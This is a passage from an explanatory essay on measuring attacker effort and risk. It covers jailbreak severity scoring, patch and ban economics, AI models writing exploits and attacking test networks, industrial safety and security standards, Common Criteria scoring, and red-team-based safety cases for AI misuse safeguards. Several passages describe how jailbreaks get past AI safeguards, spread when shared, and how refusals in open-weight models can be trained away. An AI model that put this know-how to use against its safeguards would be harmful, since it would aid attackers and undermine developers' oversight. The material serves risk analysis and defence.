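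Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks scores these two kinds of effort separately. One score measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and another measures how much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack. A jailbreak that specialists spent months finding and reported only to the developer gets zero on the first score. It would get the maximum as soon as somebody published it, even though neither the model nor the jailbreak had changed. The other two scores measure how many different tasks the jailbreak works on and how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools.

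Repairs work in the other direction. Suppose that an attacker needs D days to find each new jailbreak and that the developer stops it L days after the attacker first uses it. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

L/(L + D)

If D is two days and repairs take two weeks, the share is 88%. If repairs take one day, it falls to 33%. Speed of repair can therefore matter as much as the difficulty of the first breach, and the effort figures don't include it. Anthropic says it will start deploying defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed them, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. This helps against jailbreaks the developer hears about, but does little against someone who keeps a jailbreak secret or already has the one answer they needed.

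Developers can also ban people who keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has probability p of succeeding and probability b of getting the account banned instead. The attacker then needs this many accounts on average:

1 + b/p

With p at 0.1% and b at 2%, that is 21 accounts. Bans are a nuisance if accounts are free and anonymous, but replacing banned accounts could be the largest part of the cost if each account requires an identity check. Bans should hinder random search most because it makes so many bad attempts. No published figure shows how much difference they make. The UK AI Security Institute lists bans among the safeguards that companies use but does not measure their effect. Timm and colleagues' dollar figures cover only the charges for each attempt, and bounty participants have permission to attack.

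None of these measures works for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't repair a copy that someone else holds or ban its user. The attacker can also switch off any separate classifier and cheaply train the model not to refuse.

### When the attacker is an AI

Anthropic's automated attacker shows how AI changes the effort behind a jailbreak. A developer has little to fear from a person who gives up after an evening, but a program can make 400 attempts at a task, and anyone who has it can start 1,000 copies. Expert hours are then a poor measure of effort, because the attacker is mostly paying for computing. Computing costs can also fall quickly. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the software around one AI agent, and the agent then needed only about 13% as much text to reach the same success rate on hacking tasks.

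AI also reduces the work that follows a jailbreak. McQueen and colleagues assumed in 2005 that an expert needs 5.8 days to produce an exploit for a known vulnerability. In one test in Anthropic's system card, models had to write working exploits from crashes that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%, so the average number of trials per exploit fell from about 11 to just over one. The test left out some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox that contains an attack, so it overstates what the models could do to an ordinary user. But any estimate of attacker effort that treats the time to write an exploit as fixed is now out of date.

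The UK AI Security Institute tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are small networks built for such tests. In June 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 had taken over one simulated company network from start to finish in 6 out of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker making three independent attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. On a similar network with basic security measures, no model had reached the end, though the best got to step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 also failed on a simulated industrial control system, which the earlier Mythos Preview had completed in 3 out of 10 attempts.

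These results come from test ranges where alarms are recorded but no one acts on them, and where the model starts with access to the network and a stated goal. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the staff and make the next two fail. The institute concluded only that Mythos 5 can attack small, weakly protected networks once it is inside. An attacker with that access, though, now needs the use of such a model more than years of training, and must either jailbreak a protected one or wait for an unprotected one.

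Attackers may not have to wait long for an open-weight model with similar abilities. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An attacker who can wait that long may never need to jailbreak Fable 5, however much time and money testers had to spend. The institute still thinks strong safeguards are worth having, because the delay gives defenders time to use the same abilities first, for instance to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers can look for them.

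## How standards and safety cases combine the two kinds of evidence

The emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant has to work both when a part wears out and when someone is trying to disable it. Its engineers usually follow two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC): IEC 61508, which mainly covers unintentional failures, and IEC 62443, which covers attacks on industrial control systems.

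### Safety levels and security levels

Each standard has four levels. The software company itemis lists the safety levels, and *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from the industry alliance ISAGCA, describes the security levels.

| Level | Safety: probability of failure on demand (pfd) | Security: what the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | casual or accidental violations |
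| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | simple attacks with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | sophisticated attacks with extended resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

Safety and security levels in the same row are not equivalent, so a system can need safety level 3 and security level 1. The pfd column is for systems that rarely face a demand. For systems in constant use, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures to fewer than one per 100,000 hours at level 1 and fewer than one per 100 million hours at level 4.

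A system's owner can use its safety level to calculate how often it should fail. At level 3, a system that faces ten demands a year should fail less than once a century. Security levels don't allow this calculation, because they describe attackers in words and give no probability that an attack will succeed. Security level 4 is harder to achieve than level 3, but the definitions don't specify how much harder a level 4 system is to breach.

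For software, the two kinds of level are more alike than they appear in the table, because both rely on requirements. According to itemis, the probabilities apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. For faults in software or in a specification, IEC 61508 sets requirements for the development process. According to IEC's website, a system reaches a security level by meeting that level's list of requirements or by using other measures that compensate. The US government's Orange Book graded computers in much the same way.

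A full security level is a list of seven numbers, one for each area of protection, such as access control or confidentiality. IEC's example of (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) could suit part of a factory where confidentiality matters little. ISAGCA distinguishes the level an owner wants, the level a product can provide and the level the finished installation achieves. A product that can provide level 3 may achieve less if somebody configures it badly.

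Safety and security measures can also conflict. Locking an account after several wrong passwords slows an attacker, but it could keep an operator from shutting down a reactor. IEC 62443 therefore forbids access controls that block essential functions. IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) combines hazard and threat analysis in one process, which includes a step for resolving conflicts.

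IEC 61508 still leaves most of the security work to other standards. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft third edition of the standard, requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards. If they find a foreseeable threat, they must protect against it throughout the system's life, but the draft refers them to IEC 62443 for the details. In the mailing-list post *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, one specialist, who had cut back work on the standard over the issue, complained that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out" of an earlier draft. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

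### Scoring the effort of an attack

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, come closer to measuring effort. Their *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives evaluators a table of points for the five things an attack requires. Evaluators could use the table, for example, to score an attack in which one expert takes three weeks to extract a key from a payment terminal.

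| Factor | Range of points | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | one expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few people) | documents shared under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | two weeks with a terminal | 4 |
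| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | specialised tools that anyone can buy | 4 |

The total is 21. Scores up to 9 count as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and above 24 as Beyond High, so this attack needs an attacker with High potential. If it works, the terminal resists only attackers up to Moderate, and it fails its evaluation if the maker claimed resistance to High. No number of failed attacks can make up for this successful one, so the rating is closer to a worst case than to an average, although it covers only the attacks the evaluators thought of.

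The bands are hard to turn into probabilities. By the same table, an attack that takes a layman seven months but requires nothing else scores 19 (Moderate), while one that takes an expert one day and requires custom-made equipment and closely guarded information scores 20 (High). The Common Criteria describe the values as "not mathematically proven" and say that evaluators may need to adjust them. The basic score also leaves out luck, so an attack that works one time in 100 can get the same score as one that always works.

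One worked example in the methodology is a terminal that people unlock with a code of at least four digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 3456 are forbidden, which leaves 5,026 four-digit codes. An attacker who can try one code a minute without locking the terminal needs about 42 hours on average to find a four-digit code. The methodology scores this attack at one point and places it below Basic. But by its own tables, the time and the easy access are worth one point each, so the total should be two, and Basic starts at zero, so neither score is below it. These errors don't change the conclusion that the code is weak. The rules against repeats and runs stop users from picking some obvious codes, but they also help the attacker by ruling out almost half of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes.

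The score can fall sharply when somebody shares an attack. If the expert publishes a program that extracts the key within minutes, the next attacker needs no expertise, secret documents or special tools. The only remaining point is for easy access, so the total falls from 21 to 1. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) allows for this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its use, but it then adds the two scores. The sum reflects the difficulty for the first attacker, while anyone who copies the attack faces only the difficulty of using it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, describes the scaling of attacks on connected devices as "catastrophic", though makers can often repair such devices remotely.

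The Common Criteria do not estimate how often attacks will happen. According to the standard, motivation is a poor guide to their frequency, except at the extremes, where an attack is either imminent or not expected at all.

### Reopening a safety case

A score for each attack still doesn't show whether the whole system is safe enough to use. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, operators have to show this in a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports detailed claims and those claims support a general one. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, argued that an insecure system is also unsafe. Engineers who take attackers into account therefore have to recheck every claim in the existing case.

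Their example is an outline case for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. The main claim is that the pump will work properly, now and in the future. To support it, the engineers claim that staff have the right training, the pump is configured correctly, the purchased pump matches the one that experts evaluated, and the evaluated pump was safe.

Attackers affect nearly all of these. A purchased pump might differ from the evaluated one because of a manufacturing fault or because somebody tampered with it on the way to the hospital. Claims about the future have to allow for attackers who get better every year while the pump stays the same, so the hospital may have to replace it sooner. The evidence also needs to be re-examined, since a compromised testing tool could insert harmful code or hide its findings.

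The case also has to support new claims that the pump does not leak information that would help an attacker and that nobody can use the pump to attack other equipment. An ordinary safety case can mostly ignore confidentiality, because accidents rarely depend on who has read the design documents.

Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that attacks can undermine the independence of safety barriers. If an alarm and an automatic valve each fail on one demand in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. But if technicians update both from the same laptop, an attacker who infects the laptop can disable them together, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

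The list of hazards stays the same, because an overdose harms the patient whatever caused it, but the engineers' judgement of how likely each hazard is to cause harm may change a great deal. Bloomfield and colleagues do not quantify that change, and they expect it to be difficult to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

### Adding accidents and attacks together

A simple model puts both kinds of failure in one sum:

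expected failures a year = N × pfd + A × F(e)

N is the number of ordinary demands a year and A is the number of attack campaigns. F(e) is the chance that a campaign succeeds with effort e. It equals 1 − R(e), where R is Littlewood and colleagues' security function.

An online service might have a pfd of one in a million and face a million ordinary demands and 100 attack campaigns a year, with each campaign having a 50% chance of success. On average, ordinary use would cause one failure a year and attacks would cause 50. Reducing the pfd tenfold would lower the total only from 51 to 50.1, but cutting the attackers' chance of success to 5% would lower it to 6.

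Making attacks harder has a less simple effect than cutting F directly. If breaches come at a constant rate per hour of effort and take 50 hours on average, a 35-hour campaign succeeds about half the time. Raising the average to 500 hours lowers that chance to just under 7%. So making a breach take ten times as much effort reduces successful attacks by a factor of about seven.

In other systems the pfd matters just as much. Suppose a reactor has one emergency a year and its shutdown system has a pfd of 0.001. If somebody attacks the system once every ten years with a 1% chance of success, the two terms are equal, at one failure per 1,000 years each.

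The model treats every failure as equally bad, although an attacker can choose the moment when a failure does the most damage. It also treats A as fixed, but an easy target may attract more attacks. Putting the average effort into F can also give the wrong answer when campaigns differ in length. If 90 of the 100 campaigns last five hours and ten last 305 hours, the average is still 35 hours. The short ones succeed about 10% of the time and the long ones almost always, so the total is about 19 successes instead of the 50 calculated from the average. Calculating F for each length of campaign and then averaging the results corrects this error.

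The largest omission is that one attack can serve many attackers. Suppose that each of the 100 campaigns has only a 1% chance of finding a way in by itself. If they all work alone, one success a year is the average. Now suppose that they come one after another, and that the first to succeed publishes the method, which works for everyone after that. The chance that somebody has succeeded by campaign k is 1 − 0.99^k, and adding this up over all 100 campaigns gives

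expected successes = 100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

Sharing has multiplied the expected number of break-ins by 37, even though the first break-in is just as hard. There is also a 37% chance that nobody gets in all year, so the owner could infer little about the next year from a clean record. A quick repair would interrupt the sequence.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

AI developers face the same problem when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough for release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could turn the hours testers spend into an estimate of harm. It considers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

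First, experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Paid testers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed after each hour of work. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the experiment, so testers only learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures. The result is E(r), the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

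The annual risk is then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) is the distribution of how long people keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after trying for time t. The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of different lengths, as was also necessary for attack campaigns in the simple model.

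The developer estimates p(t) without safeguards and then stretches it to allow for the time that attackers lose. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, so

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

For example, the novice needs 30 days to make 120 requests at four a day. If getting past the safeguards for all of them takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success as in 30 days without the safeguards.

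The invented numbers below assume ten attempts a year and safeguards that make everything take three times as long.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success without AI | With unprotected AI | With protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 6 | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| 90 days | 3 | 4% | 30% | 8% |
| 270 days | 1 | 15% | 60% | 30% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.33 | 2.40 | 0.66 |

Clymer and colleagues measure the risk the AI adds by subtracting the risk without AI from the risk with it. (Their printed formula for the risk without AI uses the curve for unprotected AI, apparently by mistake.) In the example, unprotected AI adds 2.07 successes a year and protected AI adds 0.33. The safeguards remove 84% of the added risk, but the protected AI still doubles the risk that existed without it. The developer would multiply these numbers by D and compare the result with a limit set in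 advance.

Of these inputs, only E(r) comes from watching people attack the safeguards. Experts have to guess how many attempts there will be, how long they will last, how much damage a success would do and how often people would succeed without AI. Tests of the model's abilities help to estimate the success rate with unprotected AI, but nobody can run the real experiment. If the experts guessed that one of the six shortest attempts in the example would last 270 days instead, the estimated risk added by the protected AI would rise by more than 40%.

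Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they admit that some of its assumptions are false. They want developers to compensate with cautious choices, such as using testers who are more skilled than novices and letting them choose the order of the requests, so they can start with the easiest. These choices are cautious only for the attackers the case describes, so a low estimate would not show that the safeguards can stop a government.

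The formula also treats attempts as independent, which would be false if attackers shared a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if one suddenly appeared and the safeguards stopped working. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers still have months of other work to do. The hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would be in time. It also pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice could afford.

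The three-month figure comes from example settings and does not describe any real model. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news. And the argument fails for harm that takes only a few days or a few requests. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem, and many cyberattacks are probably among them.

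### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both accuracy and resistance to attack but sets no numerical threshold for either. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. They must also resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data. Average accuracy on ordinary inputs can meet the requirement to state accuracy, but it cannot show that a system resists attack.

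The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must test them with simulated attacks and protect them from theft. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to use safeguards that hold up well enough against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. They must also name the kinds of attacker their theft protection should stop, much as IEC 62443 does. Under the code, developers propose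 what "well enough" means for each model, and they can express their risk estimates in words or scores as well as probabilities.
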